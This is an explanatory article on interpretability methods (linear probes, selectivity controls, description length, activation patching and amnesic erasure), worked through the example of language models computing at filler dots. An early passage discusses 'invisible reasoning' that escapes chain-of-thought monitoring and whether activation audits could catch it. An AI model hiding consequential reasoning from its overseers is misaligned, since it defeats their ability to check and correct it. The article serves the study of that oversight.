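# Showing That a Language Model Computes at Particular Token Positions

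## What it means for a computation to happen at a token position

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can often read information from these numbers that doesn't appear in the text, such as a partial sum or the name of a country that a question refers to only indirectly. This may mean that the model was working on the problem at that point in the text, but there are several other possible explanations. Telling them apart requires experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

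In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks asked large open-weights models questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, but the prompt included a row of, say, ten dots between the question and the word "Answer:". The dots were the same for every question, so they carried no information about Mozart. DeepSeek V3 still got more of these sums right with a long row of dots than with none (about 72% against 54%), and the researchers could usually read the unwritten number, here 35, from the activations at the dots. An intermediate value is a quantity, like 35 here, that the model needs to reach the answer but that never appears in the text.

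Whether the model computes anything at the dots matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading their output. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and an overseer who checks it relies on the text to show the model's reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) call consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in the output "invisible reasoning". Brauer and colleagues respond that an auditor with access to the activations may still be able to see it. However, an auditor who reads 35 from the activations at a dot still needs to know whether the model uses that 35 to reach its answer.

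### The grid of layers and positions

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are easiest to picture as a grid. Each column is a token position, one place in the input or output sequence, and each row is a layer. The Mozart prompt has columns for the pieces of the question, then ten for the dots, then a few for "Answer:". The model produces 128 from the last column, the answer position.

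Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer changes it in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in equations that come to this, leaving aside some rescaling:

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\left(x_1^{l-1}, \ldots, x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l\left(m_i^l\right)$$

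The first step is attention, and the second is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both add to the position's existing vector instead of replacing it. This vector, which each layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added since. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so 35 can remain in a column long after the step that put it there, even if no later layer uses it.

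Vectors from other columns enter these equations only through attention. At position $i$, each of an attention layer's several heads compares a query vector made at $i$ with a key vector made at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ to compute a weight $a_{ij}$. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors from these positions, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token's stream to another's.

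The MLP takes only $m_i^l$ as input, so it computes within one column. Ferrando and colleagues report a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory in which patterns in the input trigger stored contents. Under this interpretation, the MLP would be a natural place to look up the age at which Mozart died. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes each layer as a read step by attention followed by a compute step by the MLP. This is a good first approximation, but attention also does some computation. For example, a head that reads 35 from one column and 93 from another adds their vectors together as it moves them.

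The restriction to positions up to $i$ is the causal mask. The computation at the fourth dot can use the question and the first three dots, but not the fifth dot or "Answer:". The equations also show that a column can only use what another column held one layer below, so information moves rightwards and upwards through the grid. If 35 first appears at the fourth dot after layer 30, it can reach the answer position at layer 31 at the earliest, and the model must add 93 in the layers that remain. Ten dots give the model ten more columns to work in but no extra rows. When the model writes a word, the token it chooses becomes the input to the next column and starts again from the bottom row. This can't happen with dots that are already in the prompt, because the next token is fixed in advance and the model's prediction at each dot goes unused.

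As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, the model first runs through the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values from every layer in the KV cache. For each new token, it then computes one new column, adds that column's keys and values to the cache, and attends to everything in it. Later positions get information from an earlier one only through its keys and values, so the cache entries for the fourth dot contain everything the rest of the run can obtain from it. An experimenter can therefore change what the dots pass on, without changing the question, by editing only the dots' cache entries.

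### Reading the activations, and positions without words

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as a person's age at death, from the activations at a chosen layer and position. Darade and Thorat (2026) state in *Represented Is Not Computed* that a probe's success means the information is accessible to a simple readout. The test doesn't use the model's later layers.

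The logit lens needs no labelled examples. A transformer turns its last-layer vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same output step to a vector from an intermediate layer, so a researcher can see whether "35" scores highly at a dot. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a small change at the intermediate layer would alter the final layer, averaged over many positions and inputs.

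Filler tokens are tokens with no content relevant to the task, placed between the question and the answer. They may be dots, the numbers 1 to 10, or a list of animals. Baherwani and colleagues require the same sequence to follow every question, so the tokens themselves contain no information about any particular problem.

A latent thought is a hidden state that the model takes as its next input in place of a written token. In the grid, the top of one column becomes the bottom of the next, without the model choosing a word in between. Latent thoughts restart at the bottom row, as written words do, but they are as unreadable to a human as a row of dots.

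### Presence, use and local computation

Suppose that a probe recovers 35 at the fourth dot. A researcher might go on to assert any of three things, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- The presence claim: the activations at the fourth dot contain 35 in a form that a researcher can decode.
- The use claim: the model's output depends on the 35 at the fourth dot.
- The local computation claim: the layers at the fourth dot were the first to work out 35, and did not receive it from another position.

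The probe's result is consistent with different computations. Attention may have brought "Mozart", "age" and "died" to the dot, where an MLP looked up the number. Or an MLP at the question mark may have looked it up some layers earlier, and an attention head copied 35 to the dot. In either case, the answer position might then read 35 from the dot, or it might read from the question mark instead.

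| History of 35 at the fourth dot | Present | Used there | Worked out there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dot's layers retrieve it, and the answer position reads it | yes | yes | yes |
| The dot receives a copy, and the answer position reads it | yes | yes | no |
| The dot's layers retrieve it, and nothing reads it | yes | no | yes |
| The dot receives a copy, and nothing reads it | yes | no | no |

The "present" column is the same in every row, so a probe's accuracy at the fourth dot cannot be used to determine which row is true. The table also shows that something can be computed locally without being used. Someone who says that a model "thinks at the dots" usually means the top row, and has to establish both local computation and use.

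In real models, a value can sometimes be decoded at a position where the model does not use it to produce its answer. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts asking for the capital of a city's country. The country is the intermediate value, and the prompts never name it. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout recovered the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the entire vector there with one from a prompt about a city in another country left the answer unchanged at every layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the last token of the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts, so probing only the end of the prompt would have pointed to the wrong position.

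Darade and Thorat found that a model's output can depend on a position without depending on the quantity that a probe decodes there. They trained small transformers to output the digit that multiplies $B^D$ when a number $N$ is written in base $B$. The textbook method divides $N$ by $B^D$, and linear probes recovered this quotient from the position of $D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the position of $D$ with those from another problem. When the two problems differed in $D$, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. When they differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed, although the quotient was different. The output positions were therefore using $D$ from that position, but not the quotient. A claim that a model uses a position should therefore also specify which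 quantity it uses from there.

The same goes for local computation, since 35 and 128 may arise in different columns. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied sums such as A + B + C, which Llama-3-8B answers without written working. They removed the information that tokens had received from one another in nearly the first half of the layers. After that, they let only the last token attend to the others, and only in two layers, though every position could still attend to the first token of the sequence. On the sums that the intact model got right, the pruned model was still right 99.5% of the time. The earlier positions needed only to supply the numbers, and the last column could do all the adding. The Mozart sum may work similarly, with 35 coming from a dot and the addition taking place entirely at the answer position. Testing this requires intervening on the routes into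 a position as well as on the position itself.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Claims about use come in two forms, and different experiments test them. One is that a position is necessary, meaning that the output fails without it. To test this by ablation, an experimenter overwrites the activations at the ten dots with something that contains no trace of Mozart's age and checks whether the model still answers 128.

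A position is sufficient, in the sense most relevant here, if changing its content alone can change the output. The test, called activation patching, uses two runs. In the donor run, the question is about Kierkegaard, who died at 42, so the sum is 42 + 93 = 135. The experimenter copies only the activations at the dots into the target run, where the question is still about Mozart. If the model then answers 135, the activations from the dots were enough to override the question about Mozart, even though the answer position could still attend to it directly. The effect can also be partial. Brauer and colleagues, who ran this kind of swap, recorded both how often the donor's answer ranked first among possible next tokens and how far it rose in that ranking.

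A position often has one of the two properties without the other. If the question mark also holds 35, the answer position can use that copy when the dots are removed. This backup computation makes the dots look unnecessary even though patching them changes the answer. A token like the colon in "Answer:" may only mark where a number should go. Overwriting it could ruin the output, but patching it in from the Kierkegaard run would change nothing, because it does the same job in both runs. Neither test shows where a value was computed. A 42 that the dots had merely received from the question mark would push the answer towards 135 just as much as one computed at the dots.

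Mamidanna and colleagues call a set of routes "sufficient" only if the model still answers correctly when everything else is disabled. This is a much stricter requirement than being able to change the output.

### Rival explanations

The two observations about the dots are that 35 is readable there and that the model does better with them than without. At least five explanations account for one or the other without the answer depending on any retrieval or addition at the dots. They are an unread by-product, a relayed copy, an imminent word, a change of format or length, and an attention sink.

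Unread by-products are a normal result of how transformers learn. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position will also appear at positions where it is not. Weights that retrieve an age at the question mark could retrieve it again at every dot, to no effect. Training can also lead the model to compute things at earlier positions that are useful later, because errors at later positions adjust the earlier computation through attention. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. They found little of it in language models the size of GPT-2 and more in the larger Pythia 2.8B. We should therefore expect both idle and useful content at a dot.

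When a dot only relays a copy, the answer depends on the dot even though the computation happened elsewhere. Copies are also very common. In Shalev Merin's tests, every token that the experiment varied left a trace at the last position of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. If copies of 35 and 93 are both present at a dot, a linear regression fitted to predict their sum can add them and output 128 even if the model has not added them.

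In written reasoning especially, a probe may find a value only because the model is about to write it. Just before a model writes "35", its residual stream has to favour the token "35", and a probe there will find it however the model arrived at it. When Brauer and colleagues let DeepSeek V3 write out its steps on a set of equations, each value surfaced directly before the place where the model wrote it. This explanation is much less plausible at the fourth dot, where the next token is another dot, but it still applies at the answer position, where the next token is by definition 128.

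Ten extra tokens also have effects unrelated to Mozart. They move the answer further from the question, change the attention weights and may act as a cue about the kind of answer to give. Baherwani and colleagues found that, on multiplication problems without worked examples, filler still helped when they prevented it from attending to anything before it. The filler columns had no access to the question, so the improvement must have come from something like these effects rather than from work on the problem in those columns.

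Finally, a dot might serve as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no relevant information to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and in many models it puts it on the first token. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to that token severely reduced performance, even though the same token opens every prompt and so can't hold information about a particular sum. A dot in the same role would look necessary in an ablation even if it held no information about the question. Brauer and colleagues reject this explanation for their dots because patching in the dots from another question pushed the model towards that question's answer, which a dot that was only a sink could not do.

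## Reading information out of a position with a probe

To test whether the activations at the fourth dot contain Mozart's age at death, a researcher needs many questions of the same form about different people. The researcher runs the model on each question and records the vector at one position and one layer, together with the correct age. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the age from these vectors, keeping the language model's weights fixed.

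### Fitting and testing a linear probe

The property determines the form of the probe. A number such as an age calls for linear regression, while a property with a fixed set of values, such as a country, calls for a linear classifier. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write the two as

$$\hat{y} = w^\top (h - \bar{h}) + b_0 \qquad\qquad p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W(h - \bar{h}) + b\right)$$

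Here $h$ is the activation vector and $\bar{h}$ is its average over the training examples. Training sets the other quantities. In the regression, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the predicted age rises as $h$ moves further along it. In the classifier, each row of $W$ is a direction for one possible value, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

A researcher also has to choose which position and layer to probe. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* describes an experiment in which the position mattered more. Two language models steered an agent through grid mazes while writing out their reasoning, and the researchers used probes to predict the next move. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. But at the positions where the Jacobian lens gave the most weight to words about direction, a linear probe was right 80% of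 the time, compared with 61% at random positions. A researcher who probes only one position can easily miss information that is readable a few tokens away.

Trying many layers and reporting the best one slightly overstates the result, because some layer will do well by luck. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Character Information in Language Models* by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting the accuracy on another. Reporting the highest accuracy across layers instead would have added between 0.001 and 0.019.

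The test questions must also be about people who don't appear in the training data. If the training data include "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" and the test includes "the age at which Mozart died plus 12", a probe can identify Mozart and output the age, 35, that it learned in training. Acharya and colleagues, who probed for the spelling of words, put each word in either the training data or the test data, but not both.

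Finally, the score needs a baseline. The simplest is to guess the most common value every time, but this is often too easy to beat. If the questions are about Romantic poets and popes, a probe that can tell poets from popes will predict ages better than chance without reading anyone's age. A better baseline is a predictor that uses only superficial features of the input, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe on the last token of a programming problem to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve it. Longer problems might be harder, so the study removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations. The probe still scored 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

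The logit lens needs no fitting because it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$ with the model's own output matrix $W_U$. Nobody trains $W_U$ on the ages, so the lens cannot memorise them. However, it only detects information that is already in the format the model uses to write words. At layer 15 in the maze experiment, the direction word that the Jacobian lens ranked highest was the right move 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 80% for the trained linear probe.

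### Random labels and selectivity

By 2019 researchers had used probes to find many grammatical properties in language models' activations, and it was unclear how much of this success belonged to the probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. Alongside the real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. "Dog" might be a verb wherever it appeared. The activations can't have any structure that matches these labels, so the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

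$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a researcher sorts ages at death into five equally common bands, so that guessing is right 20% of the time. A linear probe, tested on 200 questions about people who also appear in the training data, gets 90% right. The researcher then gives each person a random band and retrains the probe, which now gets 60% right. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two scores, 30 points. A larger, nonlinear probe gets 92% right with the real bands and 88% with the random ones. It is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, so it could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorising each person's band.

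Hewitt and Liang found much the same in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

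Selectivity is still in common use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the original definition, and Wang and colleagues use selectivity to measure whether a concept is decodable. But the original control task doesn't work at filler tokens, because every dot is the same word and would get the same random label. A control task for filler tokens has to assign the random labels to the people in the questions instead.

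A probe trained on many positions can also use the position to make its predictions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early an activation came. One control gave all the activations from a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so their predictions relied on more than the position.

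Recent studies often combine several controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, probes given only a random compression of the activations to 64 numbers, and a classifier given only the set of words in the text. The classifier is especially relevant to intermediate values because it estimates how much of the probes' score can be reached without the model.

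### How hard the information is to extract

Accuracy on its own doesn't show how much training a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels with no compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, so that a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total cost is

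$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the activation vector and the label of example $j$, and $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

For the five age bands, an uncompressed label takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Suppose a probe gives the right band a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 of 1,000 examples. The first 100 labels take 232 bits and the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 369 bits. If the probe instead guessed at random until it had seen 800 examples and then reached 0.9, the total would be 1,888 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the ages are much easier to extract in the first case.

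Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. At the first layer above the embeddings, a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones, but the code length for the random labels was more than five times as long (515 kilobits against 96). At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code length was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten versions of the probe at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

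Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If a probe measures how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$, then the quantity of interest is the mutual information

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

which is the uncertainty about $T$ minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $R$. The activations are a fixed function of the input text $S$, and no processing can add information about $T$ that the input lacked, so $I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$. In the Mozart example, the name settles the age. The word "Mozart" therefore already contains all the information there is about the 35, and nothing that happens in the network can increase it.

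Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone measuring information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and shouldn't penalise it for memorising. They suggested that researchers should instead study how easy the information is to extract, which nobody had defined well. Description length is one attempt to define it.

Their argument assumed that different inputs never produce identical activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that, under standard conditions on how a transformer is built and trained, two different prompts almost surely give different last-layer vectors at their last tokens. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no matching vectors. Under the causal mask, the vector at the fourth dot is the same as if the prompt ended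 there, so the result applies to the dot too. In principle, someone with that vector and a biographical dictionary could work out that the question was about Mozart and look up his age, even if the model had never retrieved it. This would be difficult in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts with an algorithm that uses the vectors at every position, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently.

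This is a good reason to keep the probe simple in experiments on positions, and to test it on people who were not in its training data. A linear probe cannot store a list of people and their ages, so if it predicts the ages of these new people, the model must have put something close to the age into the vector.

### Information the model has no need for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network's activations contain only what its task requires. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present. For one network design, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-only training and 82.9% accurate after training on an equal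 amount of mixed-tense data. Chance accuracy was 50%.

Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full data from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But networks trained from scratch could also encode information that their task didn't require. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, they inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe identified the strings with a "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

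These models were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, but there is similar evidence from transformers. Wang and colleagues followed twelve concepts, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia language models. They measured how well a probe could decode each concept and how strongly the model's prediction error responded to changes along the probe's directions. Decodability mostly kept rising or levelled off, but for several concepts the sensitivity peaked early and then declined. A concept that was easy to decode at the end of training therefore did not necessarily matter more to the model's predictions.

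A model's answers can also disagree with what a probe finds. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is to leave, although Mary is the nearer name. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about such sentences correctly 25% of the time, while a linear probe on its best layer identified the right person 90% of the time.

### Comparing one position with others

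Because attention copies information freely, a high score at the fourth dot is weak evidence that the information is specific to that dot. The researcher should run the same procedure at the other dots, the question mark, the end of the name and the answer position. Each position needs its own probe, since the model may encode the same information differently elsewhere. In the maze experiment, probes trained on sentence-ending punctuation worked there but did poorly at other positions.

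Acharya and colleagues made such a comparison on 16 models. They probed for properties such as a word's last letter, first at the word's own tokens in a sentence that didn't prompt for any such property, and then at the final token of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. Probes could already read the last letter from the word's own tokens, and 73% of this signal, measured above a baseline that used only superficial features of the word, was in the input embedding. A probe that succeeds at the final token may therefore be reading information that was already in the word's embedding.

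The results for word length were different. A linear probe beat the baseline by only 0.003 at the word's last token, but by 0.383 at the final token of the question when three worked examples preceded the question. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the length at the answer position. This is plausible, but a linear probe can't rule out that the length was already encoded at the word in a nonlinear form. In larger models, the last letter was easier to read at the answer position than at the word itself. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the model had computed something there, combined information from several tokens, or only changed the information's format.

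Small differences between positions deserve little weight. When Acharya and colleagues changed the opening of a sentence from "The word" to "In the word", accuracy at the same word rose by two to five percentage points. A three-point difference between the fourth dot and the fifth could easily have an equally trivial cause. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports a much clearer difference from a control on written reasoning. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one of several candidate answers, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. At random other positions in the same reasoning, accuracy was 20%, no better than guessing.

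Probing an untrained model shows how much of a probe's score comes from the network's structure and its inputs. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through a network with random weights, and a linear probe on the result labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer. In an untrained transformer, attention still mixes vectors from earlier positions into later ones, so traces of a name can reach the dots without any learned computation. A trained model that lacks the proposed mechanism is a stricter comparison, and it sometimes shows the same pattern.

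The input embedding of a filler token such as a dot is the same after every question, so a probe on it will perform at chance whatever the model does later. The comparison should use the input embeddings of the person's name. If a linear probe can predict ages from these, the dots may only be receiving a copy of information already in the name's embeddings. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the token itself is still very easy to identify from the first few layers, so probing those layers at the name is a poor substitute for this test.

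### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that the information is missing. The information may be there in a form that no linear probe can read. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate at identifying which word another word grammatically depends on, against 89.0% for a simpler probe, although its low selectivity makes that gain hard to interpret. The probe may also have had too few training examples. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information about parts of speech the transformer BERT's activations contain than ordinary word embeddings do. In theory this difference cannot be negative, but their estimates were negative for six of eleven languages because their probes could not learn the relationship well enough from the available data.

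Training the probe can also fail. Han and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment on Qwen3.5-4B with the model's thinking mode on and a different probe that used attention over all the preceding text. Only 2 of the 12 probes for the next candidate got better at predicting their own training data. The researchers therefore reported no accuracy and did not treat the experiment as a negative result. Before interpreting a chance-level score, a researcher should at least check that the probe fits its training examples.

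Planting a known signal tests the sensitivity of the whole procedure. The researcher adds a vector $e_y$ that stands for the correct label $y$ to every activation,

$$h' = h + \alpha e_y$$

then trains a new probe on the altered activations and reduces the strength $\alpha$ until the probe stops finding the signal. Han and colleagues did this after a probe for the model's final answer had performed poorly at the positions where the next candidate was so easy to read. It was right 22.1% of the time, and guessing would give 18.6%. For $e_y$ they used the model's own representation of the correct candidate. At full strength the probe was right 97.5% of the time, at a tenth of that strength 31.7%, and at about a thirtieth 24.9%. Since even the weakest planted signal gave a higher score than the original activations, any natural signal in the same direction was probably weaker still.

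On a second task, the probe found the planted answer at full strength but not at a tenth of that strength, where it scored 17.7% against 17.3% for guessing. A low score on that task therefore can't rule out a weak signal. Even a successful planting test covers only the direction the researcher chose, and the model may represent its final answer in another direction. For the Mozart questions, planting a vector for each age band at the dots would show how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it with the number of questions available.

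A bigger probe doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Han and colleagues trained probes of increasing size to predict the final answer from activations recorded before the model began reasoning. The larger probes only memorised more of the training data. Training accuracy rose from 30% to 96%, but held-out accuracy never exceeded 19.3%, compared with 17.6% for guessing.

### What a successful probe supports

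Suppose that a linear probe at the fourth dot predicts the age at death of people who were not in its training data. It does much better than a predictor based on the wording of the question, the same probe on the embeddings of the names, and the same probe in an untrained network. The researcher can then make a presence claim: for questions of this kind, the activations at this dot and layer contain the person's age at death in a form that a linear readout can extract. If the probe does equally well at the question mark, the claim is still true, but it is no reason to single out the dot. To find out whether the model's answer depends on the age information at the dot, the researcher has to change the activations there, for example by erasing the direction that the probe found.

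## Erasing a property to see whether the model uses it

If the model reads Mozart's age from the dots, erasing the age there should make it get the sum wrong more often. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general test. The researcher removes a property that a probe can decode, runs the rest of the model on the altered activations, and measures how much the output changes.

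### Projecting out a direction

If a linear probe's direction $w$ has length one, the researcher can remove everything that the activation vector $h$ contains along it by computing

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reading along $w$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose reading is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. Doing the same to every other vector, with its own reading in place of 2, also gives zero, so the probe's readings no longer distinguish one person from another.

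A new probe often still can. If two coordinates both rise with age, one more noisily than the other, the first probe will use a weighted sum of the two. Projecting out that sum leaves a different combination of them, which usually still has some correlation with age. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, a method that researchers first developed to remove bias from models. It works as follows:

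1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as which of five age bands a person belongs to.
2. Project the classifier's directions out of all the activations. With five bands there are up to five directions.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until a classifier does no better on held-out data than always guessing the most common value, give or take a percentage point.

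The researcher then feeds the projected activations to the next layer and lets the model finish.

### The experiments on BERT

BERT predicts words from the text on both sides. Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from its last layer, one at a time, and measured how often it still output the right word. In the main experiments the word was visible in the input, so the unmodified model was right 94% of the time.

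The experiment included two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. Almost any change to the activations does some harm, so erasing a property is evidence that the model uses it only if this does more harm than removing random directions. The second control restores the property by attaching a short learned code for the correct label to each erased vector, then retrains the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something else as well. All the figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

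| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
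| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by about 4, and restoring it brought the accuracy back. Some restored scores exceed 94% because adding labels and retraining also improves the intact model by 3 to 4 points. The mistakes were also of the expected kind. When BERT had to guess hidden words in a version of the experiment, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it guessed a noun or verb for 200 before the erasure and 3,982 after.

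The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

Probe accuracy did not predict the effect of erasure. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the two was 0.085 (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence. Probes detected these boundaries far more accurately than chance, yet erasing them made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last.

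### Copies that survive the erasure

When erasing a property has no effect, the model may still be using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that redundant representations or alternative pathways can preserve the behaviour. For example, there may be a second copy of the age at the question mark.

The property may also survive in the erased vector itself, in a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose two coordinates at a dot are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for people who died young and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else. The average is (0, 0) in both groups, and a linear probe performs at chance. An MLP in the next layer could still separate the groups by checking whether the two signs match.

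Even a linear copy of the property can survive erasure within part of the data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes between removing a property from the data as a whole and removing it within each category that matters to the task. Suppose some coordinate rises with age among composers and falls with age among popes. The two trends can cancel across the whole dataset, so an eraser that removes only the overall correlation leaves the coordinate unchanged, and the model could still use it to read a composer's age.

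### Erasing more than the property

The opposite error occurs when the erasure damages other information that the model needs. A probe trained on Romantic poets and popes may partly detect occupation instead of age. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes some information about occupation, which may make the model's sums less accurate even if the model never read the age from the dots.

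Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even under conditions that look ideal for the probe. They considered activations in which some coordinates depend only on the property and are enough to predict it perfectly, while the rest matter only to the model's task. They assumed a probe that puts the widest possible gap between its two classes. If the task coordinates happen to separate the examples nearest to the boundary, giving those coordinates some weight widens the gap, so the probe uses them even though they don't improve its accuracy. The probe's direction then includes both kinds of coordinates, and projecting it out mixes the property and task information in a way that later rounds of INLP can't undo.

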